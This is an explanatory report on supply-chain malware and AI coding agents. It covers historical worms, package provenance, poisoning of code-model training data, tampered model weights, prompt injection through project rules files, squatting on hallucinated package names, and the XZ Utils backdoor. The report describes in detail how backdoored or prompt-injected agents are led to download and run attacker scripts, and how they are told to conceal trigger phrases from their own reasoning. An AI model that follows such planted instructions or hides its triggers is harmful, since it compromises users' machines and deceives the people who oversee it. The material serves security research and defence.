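# Risks of AI-driven software and malicious code that persists or evolves after deployment

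## How software is built, installed and infected

Malicious code is code that does something harmful on a computer without the owner's approval. Some of it does its damage at once and stops, while some sits unnoticed for months, survives attempts to delete it, rewrites itself, or copies itself to other machines. All of these kinds existed before modern artificial intelligence. AI matters here because AI systems now write and install a good deal of the world's software, often without anyone reading the code, and because attackers can use the same systems.

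A *language model* is an AI system trained on text and code that produces both. A *coding agent* is a language model with tools to read files, write code and run commands. A developer states a task in ordinary language, and a program runs the model in a loop of planning, editing files and testing until the task is complete (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, *YUL*, 2026).

### The path of a small package

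Suppose a programmer writes some JavaScript that formats dates and wants to share it. She makes it a *package*, a bundle of code that other programmers can install and use in their own programs. She keeps the source code, the text that programmers write and read, in a public repository where anyone can inspect it.

Users install files built from the source code. The build may compile the code, merge several files into one or shrink it. The author can run the build on her own computer or leave it to a *build pipeline*, an automated system that compiles, tests and publishes software. The finished file is then uploaded to a *registry*, a public store from which others download packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the registry has no authoritative record of the build, because it happens elsewhere.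 The Linux distribution Debian avoids this problem by building packages on its own machines from signed source code.

A published package can contain code that its source repository lacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attempts to rebuild packages from source, calls files that appear only in the published version "phantom files". Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries using their public source, then compared the results with what users download. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, ignoring differences that do not affect the code. Most mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool, and are not a sign of tampering. Still, someone who has read the source often cannot show that users are installing the same code. A *provenance attestation*, a signed record of where and how software was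 built, helps, but only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had one.

An author has to prove who she is to release a new version. An automated pipeline cannot answer a login prompt, so many authors give it a *publishing token*, a credential that lets its holder release new versions of a package. A thief who gets the token can publish under her name, which Solarin and colleagues call a publishing compromise. In a build compromise, the attacker tampers with the tools or scripts that make the file. In either case, the repository may look clean. *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), from GitHub, which runs npm, describes a partial remedy. From around January 2027, tokens that skip the second login step can no longer be used to publish directly, and a person will have to approve any release uploaded with one.

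On the user's side, the date formatter becomes a *dependency*, a package that a program needs, directly or through another package. Most dependencies arrive through other packages. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. The npm projects named 30.9 packages on average and pulled in another 52.8 through those. Java projects named only 5.4 and pulled in another 74.9. These averages do not describe a typical program, because the counts varied widely and the projects were all popular ones, but they show how the date formatter can end up on the machine of someone who has never heard of it or its author. All the code, tools, accounts and services along this path make up the *software supply chain*.

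An *install script* is code in a package that can run when the package is installed, before anyone uses it. On npm, such scripts have run with all the privileges of the user who started the installation, according to Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, although only 2.2% of packages declare any. Until July 2026, npm ran them automatically for every dependency. Under the new default, described in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), they do not run until the project approves them. This closes the fastest route for malicious code, but the rest of the package still runs as soon as a program uses it, whether or not anyone has read it.

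### When a coding agent does the installing

Few developers check the name, source or contents of a package before they install it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) adds that when a coding agent does the installing, there is no longer even a person who might check. The agent also makes decisions the developer used to make. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks that required a feature but named no package, and recorded what the agents chose. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs (29%) where it added the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

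Nearly all the difference between good and bad runs came from whether the agent looked up version numbers. Neither agent declared an outdated version for the package registries npm and PyPI, where they mostly used installation tools that fetch the latest release. For GitHub Actions, a service for build pipelines, both agents wrote version numbers from memory, and all 60 runs used outdated versions.

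Even when an outdated package isn't malicious, it may contain flaws that attackers already know about and that a later release has fixed. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) measured this risk more directly in code changes that agents had submitted to real projects. It found that 2.46% of the versions the agents picked had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, a higher rate than for human developers. Always taking the newest release is also risky, because any newly inserted malicious code will be in it. For that reason, GitHub now makes its automatic update tool wait at least three days before it proposes an ordinary new version. Sharma and colleagues object that such delays prolong the use of outdated code. Both risks are real, so an agent that always takes the newest release will sometimes install malicious code, and one that always waits will sometimes install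 a version with known flaws.

Developers can also configure coding agents to run commands or accept tool updates without review. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 coding-agent setups and found that 409 (15.4%) either approved a broad class of commands beforehand or used a tool package without fixing its version. If the version is not fixed, a new release of the tool can reach the agent without anyone deciding to accept it.

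### Terms and stages

The *payload* is the part of malicious code that does the harm, for example by stealing passwords or deleting files. A *backdoor* is a hidden function that gives someone access or control the owner did not approve. A *trigger* is the condition that activates dormant code or a hidden behavior of a language model. Dormant code is an old idea. *Worms, Viruses, etc* (Bradner, 1989) listed the "mole" or "time bomb", a program whose hidden code runs some time after installation, often after many normal runs.

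Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, made the usual distinction between two kinds of self-copying code. A *virus* adds itself to another program and can act only when that program runs. A *worm* runs by itself and sends complete working copies to other machines. Spafford also quotes the computer scientist Fred Cohen, whose formal definition of a virus allowed for "a possibly evolved copy" of the original, so the idea that copies might differ from the original appeared early on. People now also use "worm" for code that copies itself between accounts or packages, as in recent attacks on npm, where malware used stolen credentials to publish itself in other projects.

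A piece of malicious code can go through up to seven stages in its history. Few pieces go through all seven, and the order varies.

| Stage | What happens | Example in a package |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The code gets into a program, machine or account | A thief uses a stolen publishing token to release a new version |
| Waiting | The code is present but does nothing harmful | The package formats dates correctly for weeks |
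| Activation | The trigger occurs and the payload runs | A certain date arrives, or someone installs the package |
| Persistence | The code survives restarts, updates or attempts to remove it | A second copy remains after the user deletes the package |
| Change | The code, or its next copy, takes a different form | A scanner that recognizes the old version misses the new one |
| Spread | Copies reach other machines, accounts or packages | The payload finds more tokens and publishes more infected packages |
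| Removal | People delete the copies and close the way in | The registry withdraws the release and authors replace their tokens |

### Three ways for AI to be involved

A person may use a language model to write malware. The finished code need not contain any AI, and it affects its victims as any other malware would. Defenders can try to stop the model from producing malware, or they can look for the malicious code itself, however it was written.

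An attacker may instead corrupt an AI tool that someone else relies on, so that it writes or installs harmful code for an honest user. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's machine. Altering something the tool reads or learns from can be enough, because the tool acts with the user's permissions.

An AI agent can also do harm that nobody intended, such as deleting the wrong data or entering a system unrelated to its task. In these cases there is no attacker to find, and filters against malicious input do not help much because the input may not have been malicious. The remaining defenses are to limit what the agent can do and to keep a way of stopping it. Self-copying programs posed the same problem decades before coding agents existed.

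### The Xerox PARC worms

The first network worms were research software. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. The worm was a computation spread over several of these machines, with one "segment" on each. The segments sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, and one of them searched for an idle machine, asked it to restart over the network and sent it a copy of the program. The worm did not break into machines, since an Alto had to accept the restart request. The researchers had also left out the software that would have let a worm write to a local disk.

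One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm quickly loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy had been corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly on a new one. Because the worm never received a signal from a new segment, it remained incomplete and kept searching for more machines. Some of the machines that might have been running it were behind locked doors.

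The researchers had vaguely feared something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a special network message that made every segment quit, whatever it was doing. The message stopped the worm but left about 100 dead machines around the building. They later found that a worm could also outgrow its limits without being corrupted. If a fault split the network between the two segments of a worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and recruit a replacement, so there would be two worms when the connection returned. The researchers made the segments exchange more information and had a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others. They also added a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set size.

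### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using the trust some machines gave each other's users, and guessing passwords. It had no destructive payload, deleted no files except its own and sent no stolen data back, but the number of copies caused harm.

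Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each machine, since several would slow the computer down and reveal the worm. He therefore made the程序 check for an existing copy. But an administrator could defeat this check by setting up a decoy that always answered "yes, already infected", so Morris had the worm ignore the answer one time in seven.

According to Seeley's reconstruction of the code in *A Tour of the Worm*, a new copy of the worm checked for an existing one after it was already on the machine, not before copying, as the court describes. If it found one, the two drew random numbers, and the loser marked itself to quit. One in seven new copies, chosen at random, skipped this contest and became what Seeley calls "immortal".

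By a rough calculation, this left little margin. Suppose every vulnerable machine already has the worm, and each copy gets into *r* machines a day. One arrival in seven stays, so each copy adds *r*/7 lasting copies a day. Morris relied on routine restarts to clear them, and the court put these at one every week or two, which removes between 1/14 and 1/7 of the copies daily. The total can hold steady only if *r* is at most one with weekly restarts, or at most a half with restarts every two weeks. In fact, each copy resumed attacking other machines every few minutes. At that pace, the one-in-seven rule cuts the growth rate to a seventh of what it would be with no check, but the growth is still exponential.

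That calculation assumes the rest of the check worked, but it did not. A copy that had lost the draw kept attacking machines and guessing passwords for some time before it quit. New copies did not inherit the list of machines their parent had infected, so they attacked the parent's machine again. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, also found timing faults. If several copies reached a clean machine at the same time, none of them found a resident copy, all tried to become the resident copy, and those that failed never took part in a check again. The exchange could also time out on a busy machine and leave both copies running, so the check, which was meant to prevent overload, worked less well the more overloaded a machine was.

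Seeley's log from the University of Utah shows how quickly the worm could overwhelm a machine. The computer science department's main machine normally had between 0.5 and 2 jobs waiting to run at that time of the evening. An hour and a quarter after infection, it had reached its limit of 100 active processes and was unusable. An administrator killed all the worms on it, but neighboring machines infected it again, and 21 minutes later the load was higher than before. The worm could not survive a restart, but it persisted in the network because infected machines could reinfect a cleaned one as long as the way in stayed open.

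Programmers at Berkeley released interim fixes within about twelve hours. Many sites had shut down email to keep the worm out, but it had other ways in, and the shutdown delayed some of the repair instructions by as much as twenty hours. Morris, alarmed at how fast the worm was spreading, arranged for a friend at Harvard to send out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but that message was also delayed. He had no equivalent of the Xerox stop signal, and he had included the one-in-seven rule to prevent other people from stopping the program.

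Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit held that the statute required proof only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization.

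## How malicious instructions get into AI-generated code

An attacker can get malicious instructions into code that an AI agent writes for an honest user by altering the model's training data, the model itself, or the text the agent reads while working. An attacker can also do this without altering any of them, by publishing a malicious package under a name that the model has invented.

### Poisoned training data

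Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text and code, most of it from the public web. In *fine-tuning*, it then learns from a smaller set of examples to follow instructions or do a particular job. *Data poisoning* means planting material in either dataset so that the model learns a behavior the attacker wants.

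Research on poisoned code models goes back to *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), in which Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two autocompleters, tools that suggest code as a programmer types. They wanted the tools to suggest insecure settings, such as ECB, an outdated encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. The attacker needed only a public repository popular enough for the tools' developers to include in their training data. About 600 stars, GitHub's version of "likes", put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, and online services sold stars. The planted files did not have to work, since nobody would run them.

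Schuster and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, who could retrain the autocompleter directly. In one case, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100% in every repository. In another, it rose to 73% in a single targeted repository, while the model almost never put ECB first anywhere else.

Insecure code planted openly in a model's training data is easy to find. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) checked files containing such code with a scanner, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, and it flagged all of them. They then hid the insecure code in comments, which scanners usually ignore. In a third version, they left out the most suspicious part of the code, and the model filled it in from the surrounding program. They poisoned 0.2% of a small model's fine-tuning data and asked for ten suggestions per prompt. At least one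 suggestion was insecure for about 42% of relevant prompts when the code was planted openly, 41% when it was hidden in comments and 20% when it was incomplete.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that both kinds of hiding have weaknesses. A developer can strip comments from the data before training, and a scanner can catch the flaw in the model's suggestions, where it appears undisguised. The researchers' own attack, CodeBreaker, used GPT-4 to disguise the flaws. The disguised versions got past conventional scanners and reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so developers could no longer depend on scanning the finished program as a second line of defense.

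### How many documents an attacker needs

These attacks all used fine-tuning. Pretraining uses far more data, and researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models impractical to poison. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In the training data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

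The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens. If the attack had required control of 0.1% of the data, it would have taken 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

Gibberish is easy to measure and does limited harm. In its account of the study, Anthropic left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. The study also did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

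In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it, so the attacker could change what the script did at any time without changing the model again.

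The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of odd characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Odd string |
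|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the figures look high. A score of 92.7% is possible even if only about 8% of individual tries succeed. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

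Poisoned documents that stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, while poisoned sample conversations in which an agent acted on that connection produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response that the model has imitated but does not correct a false belief. If so, poison in ordinary prose is especially hard to defend against, because it would survive later training and is also harder to filter out.

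However, the attack needed far more than 250 documents. By Hu and colleagues' count, 2,500 documents were 0.0005% of the data, so the 0.1% used in the main experiment was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure is a rough guide because it comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger. Still, a few hundred documents, which may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, may be too few to plant a command that survives later training.

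The attacker must also get those documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this through comments posted under web pages. About 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl had comments. The researchers added planted text to their own copies of those pages and ran them through the steps developers use to prepare training data. Conversion to plain text preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

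At that rate, 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, and 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million. If an attacker tried only pages with comments, about one in 25 attempts would succeed, but 500,000 documents would still take about 13 million comments. The estimate also treats every comment section as open, though some sites require a login or delete spam. Posting enough comments looks feasible for the gibberish attack and much harder for the attack on agents.

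The two studies had opposite results on model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, and larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% in one with 709 million. A speculative explanation is that fine-tuning on general conversation weakens a general preference but doesn't affect a behavior whose trigger never comes up. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

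A poisoned model does no harm until someone runs what it writes, so Hu and colleagues favor checking an agent's commands before they run. Other defenses work while the model is writing. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that design computer chips, where a flaw is permanent once the chip is made. The method compares the model's response to the full request with its response to the functional requirements alone, and it cut the success rate of planted triggers from 89% to under 3%.

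### Altered model weights

Attackers can alter a model directly instead of poisoning its training data. Many companies publish their models' *weights*, the parameters set during training, which anyone can download, alter and republish.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a developer's blog post, describes making a coding model insert backdoors by retraining only its first layer. Schneier (2025) brought the post to the attention of security specialists that February in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*. The developer started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which is freely available, and called the altered version BadSeek. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The developer trained the first layer to produce the output it would have produced if the instructions had included an order to insert a backdoor. The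 other layers, still unchanged, then carried out that order.

BadSeek, a retrained language model, added a script from one domain when a user asked for a web page. The same technique could make a fraud filter treat every email from that domain as safe. The retraining used fewer than 100 example instructions and took half an hour on one graphics processor. The post describing BadSeek is a demonstration and doesn't measure success rates, but it shows that someone with modest resources can retrain a model this way.

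The attacker still has to get people to use the altered copy. Anyone with the original weights can see that the files differ but can't tell from the numbers what the change does, and the attacker can pass it off as a small improvement. If the original publisher is the attacker, there may be no clean version to compare. BadSeek revealed its hidden instruction when asked for its instructions, though its developer thought an attacker could easily train that out. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for hidden triggers in language models, so users may no longer have to depend on a model revealing its hidden instructions.

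Code review could catch a script from a strange domain, but a programmer may run the code on her own machine before anyone reviews it. A backdoor can also be much less conspicuous than a script. The post's example is a single wrong character in a package name.

### Instructions in files that an agent reads

*Prompt injection* is text placed where a language model will read it and written so that the model follows it as an instruction. A coding agent's input mixes the user's request with project files, web pages and the output of commands. Developers train models to give the user priority, but no firm boundary separates the user's instructions from text from third parties.

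Many projects include a *rules file*, a text file that tells coding agents how to work on the project, such as which tests to run or which packages to prefer. It is an attractive target because agents are meant to obey it. An instruction to install a package would look out of place in a web page about date formats but normal in a rules file. An attacker can propose a change that adds a malicious line to the file and hope that the maintainer accepts it without much thought because it touches no program code. The line can then affect everyone who opens the project with an agent that reads the file. It also remains there for later sessions, which makes rules files useful to worms.

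Documentation, bug reports and web pages are easier to tamper with than rules files, because often anyone can write to them. But instructions placed there reach the agent only if it opens the source, and the agent has less reason to follow them. Either attack fails if the agent needs a person's approval for the harmful step and that person notices the harm. Reviewing changes to rules files as carefully as changes to code would stop many attempts earlier.

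*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with much more control, who rewrites the user's own prompt, for example by running a service that offers to improve prompts. Across six models that reason before answering, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the average success rate reached 99% in the attacker's best case. In one example, the altered prompt told the model to watch for a certain phrase, install a malicious package if it appeared, and not mention the phrase in its reasoning or answer. Because these instructions appeared to come from the user, the result mainly shows how readily models follow what they take to be the user's request, not how often they would follow the same instructions in a bug report.

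Attackers can also combine poisoned training with planted text. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the odd string reached the agent inside material such as a support ticket or log file. The string made the largest agent issue the attacker's command on about a tenth of prompts, even though it contained no instruction for a filter to catch.

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package that does not exist, an error known as *package hallucination*. This is usually harmless because the installation fails and the user or agent tries something else. But on open registries such as npm and PyPI, anyone can claim an unused name. An attacker can collect names that models tend to invent, register one and publish malicious code under it. The next time a model invents that name, the installation succeeds and the user or agent gets the malicious code.

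This attacker needs a name that the model invents repeatedly, because a name invented only once will never reach a victim. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, its training data or the victim's files.

Spracklen and colleagues carried out one of the first large studies of package names invented by language models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that they asked 16 models around 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. Some questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and language models wrote the rest. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that both this study and another by Krishna and colleagues found that the rate of invented names depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

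A newer paper, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that across eight models, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if it had included modules that come with Python and need no separate package. The sample also included some very small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters named more packages than any other, and 48% of them were invented, so the average is a poor guide to the much larger models behind leading coding agents.

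The same study tried seven remedies. Letting the models look up packages worked best and cut the rate to 11.5%. Three of the others, which change how a model chooses each token, made the problem worse. *PackMonitor* proposes monitoring the model's output during generation to prevent invented names altogether.

These remedies stop helping once an attacker registers the invented name, because the package then exists and passes a check for existence. The package's age, its author and the number of projects that already use it are better evidence of whether it is safe, although an attacker can fake some of that too. The rates in these studies measure how often models invent names, not how often attackers exploit them.

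### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can acquire something like a backdoor from clean data. For example, if a certain variable name happens to appear mostly in sound code in the data used to train a defect detector, the model may learn to treat the name as a sign of soundness and pass defective code that contains it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call these accidental shortcuts *natural backdoors*. They tested six models, from CodeBERT to GPT-3.5, on tasks such as defect detection, code search and code repair, and found natural backdoors to be common.

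Natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones but harder to tell apart from normal behavior, because their triggers are ordinary features of code. Chen and colleagues traced them partly to biases in the training data, and found that the details of the training procedure made little difference. Models fine-tuned on the same data could share the same backdoors, so an attacker could find a trigger in one model and use it against another without planting anything. Retraining a model to unlearn a trigger worked well once the trigger had been found.

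The main danger here is a wrong answer, such as a missed defect, rather than malicious code, and the models were mostly old. Even so, the finding complicates any search for sabotage, because a model that misbehaves whenever a particular word appears may have learned to do so from unbalanced data rather than from sabotage.

### Why a planted flaw can pass for a mistake

Coding models also make ordinary security mistakes without an attacker's involvement. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with access to a code-suggestion model wrote more security flaws than people without one. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* found that coding agents pick package versions with known vulnerabilities more often than human developers do.

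An attacker can take advantage of mistakes that programmers and models already make. Schuster and colleagues chose insecure settings that programmers already pick by mistake, so that the suggestions would look plausible. Before the attack, their autocompleters already gave these settings a probability of up to 20%. It is impossible to tell from the code alone whether the model learned an insecure line from careless programmers or from a saboteur, or whether a misspelled package name was made up by the model or planted by an attacker.

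How often a flaw appears, and where, can distinguish poisoning from an ordinary mistake. Suppose one model in 10,000 is poisoned, and in a certain project a poisoned model suggests an insecure setting 70% of the time, while a clean one does so 10% of the time. One insecure suggestion multiplies the odds of poisoning by seven, but the probability is still below 0.1%. After five in a row, it is about 63%, if each model's suggestions are independent of one another. A reviewer who sees one bad line therefore has good reason to call it a mistake, and only someone who compares many suggestions in the same context can find the pattern. A targeted backdoor makes the pattern harder to find, because tests outside the targeted project will look normal. Even a strong pattern does not prove intent, since a natural backdoor, which nobody planted, could also produce one.

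Anyone who has the training data can look for the source of a flaw in generated code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool that starts from a bad suggestion reported by a user. A language model describes the suggestion's unsafe logic, CodeTracer finds the most similar code in the fine-tuning files, and the model then judges whether each match contains the same unsafe logic. CodeTracer reliably identified the poisoned files across ten kinds of attack. Most tests mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones.

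CodeTracer depends on a user noticing and reporting the flaw. It searches only the fine-tuning data, so it would miss poisoned data planted in pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. It also assumes that an attack caused the bad suggestion. An honest programmer's file with the same mistake could match the description just as well, so the investigator would still have to find out who wrote the file and why.

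## Dormant code and the conditions that activate it

An attacker can make it unlikely that anyone reports a flaw by keeping the harm behind a trigger that users and testers hardly ever meet. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes such a backdoor as a rule with two branches:

*P*(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = *P*₁(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) if *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 1

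*P*(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = *P*₀(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) if *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 0

*a* is the system's next action, such as writing a line of code or running a command. Its probability depends on the current request (*x*), surroundings such as documents and tool descriptions (*e*), stored memory (*m*) and the software around the model that supplies its tools and permissions (*h*). *T* equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. *P*₁ describes the harmful behavior and *P*₀ describes the normal behavior. The attacker wants the harmful behavior to work reliably, the normal behavior to look like that of a clean system, and as few accidental activations as possible.

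In ordinary code, the rule that activates dormant code is an if-statement, which a reviewer could in principle find and read. In a language model, the rule is spread across the weights, so there is no such line to find. The rule can also be outside the model. Matsuoka lists the places where it can be and gives a different remedy for each.

| Where the rule sits | How it can get there | What removes it |
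|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Poisoned training data or an altered copy of the model | Replacing the model with a known clean one |
| Stored memory | Text that the agent saves and retrieves in later sessions | Rebuilding the memory from records of known origin |
| Configuration and add-ons | A changed startup prompt, tool description or plugin | Restoring them from a protected copy |
| Files packaged with a model | An altered template that shapes the model's prompts | Reinstalling the whole package, not only the weights |
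| Ordinary program code | A malicious package, installer or script | Rebuilding the system and replacing every credential the code could reach |

A malicious instruction on a web page becomes dormant if an agent saves it and retrieves it later. If the agent only reads the page once, the instruction's influence normally ends with the session. Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, a 2024 experiment in which Chen, Xiang and colleagues poisoned less than 0.1% of the records in agents' memories or reference collections. When the trigger appeared, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. The attack did not alter the model, so replacing the model would not have helped.

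### The odds of finding a trigger by testing

If each random test independently has probability *p* of activating a trigger, the chance that *n* tests activate it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of activating it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million tests. A computer can run a small function three million times in seconds, but three million sessions with a coding agent would be very expensive.

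If the trigger is a secret 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. A tester making a billion random guesses a second would need about 400 years for an even chance of hitting it.

The tester must also notice the harm. If the payload is a subtle security flaw that the tester recognizes half the time, the effective value of *p* halves and the number of tests needed doubles.

For language models, *p* may be higher than the trigger's exact wording suggests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response. Attackers can lower *p* by requiring several triggers at once, a design that *Lethe* (2025) describes as sharply reducing accidental activations. If two words each appear independently in one prompt in 1,000, both appear in one prompt in a million.

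Some triggers have no chance of coming up in a test. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, so a company could test the model thoroughly and then set off the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work. A delay, like the one before the second stage of the npm worm SANDWORM_MODE, can outlast the test. A trigger may also depend on a tool or memory record that exists only on the victim's system. In all these cases *p* is zero, and more tests of the same kind will not find the trigger. A good guess about the trigger helps far more. For example, someone who suspects a date trigger can change the clock and may need only one test.

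### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux distributions install by default. In 2024 an attacker using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into its library, liblzma, that would have let them run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. The attack has no known AI component, but it shows that a well-hidden trigger can take a lot of work and still be exposed by a small error.

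Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how Tan gained the trust of Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, then more useful ones. From April 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin answered that his capacity was limited, mostly because of long-term mental health problems, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and published a release for the first time in March 2023.

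The groundwork for the backdoor looked like ordinary maintenance. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that let liblzma choose between versions of a function as a program started. The backdoor later used this feature to take control before the system locked the relevant part of memory. The change could have been innocent, but the same account urged Debian in March 2024 to adopt the backdoored version.

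On 23 February 2024, Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. Testing compression software requires odd and damaged files, which nobody can review like source code. Tan's files did nothing by themselves. The script that unpacked them was a phantom file, present only in the release archive that Tan published the next day, so anyone reading the repository would have missed it. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, note that release archives normally differ from the repository, which helped hide the added script.

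Several conditions had to hold before the backdoor could act. Freund (2024), the engineer who discovered it, reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the script added the malicious code only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat-style package for one common type of Linux machine. Once installed, the code activated only in the SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to remote machines, and it stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools. The SSH server does not normally use liblzma, but some distributions had modified the server to report to systemd, the program that starts Linux services, and systemd's library depended on liblzma.

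The backdoor then replaced a function that the server uses to check signatures during login. The attacker could activate it by hiding an encrypted command in the data sent with a login attempt. An early analysis by Filippo Valsorda, reposted by Patrakov (2024), found that the backdoor ran the command only if it had been signed with the attacker's private key for that particular server. Otherwise the login continued normally. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) and an analysis on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describe the same kind of restriction. The private key was not in the code, so someone who had read all of it still could not produce the trigger. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network unless the backdoor had a bug.

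Random testing had no realistic chance of finding this trigger, but the backdoor's setup code ran even without it. Freund, who worked on the database PostgreSQL at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the backdoor used the extra half second to search the program's memory for the function it wanted to replace. In Matsuoka's terms, *P*₀ differed slightly from the behavior of a clean system.

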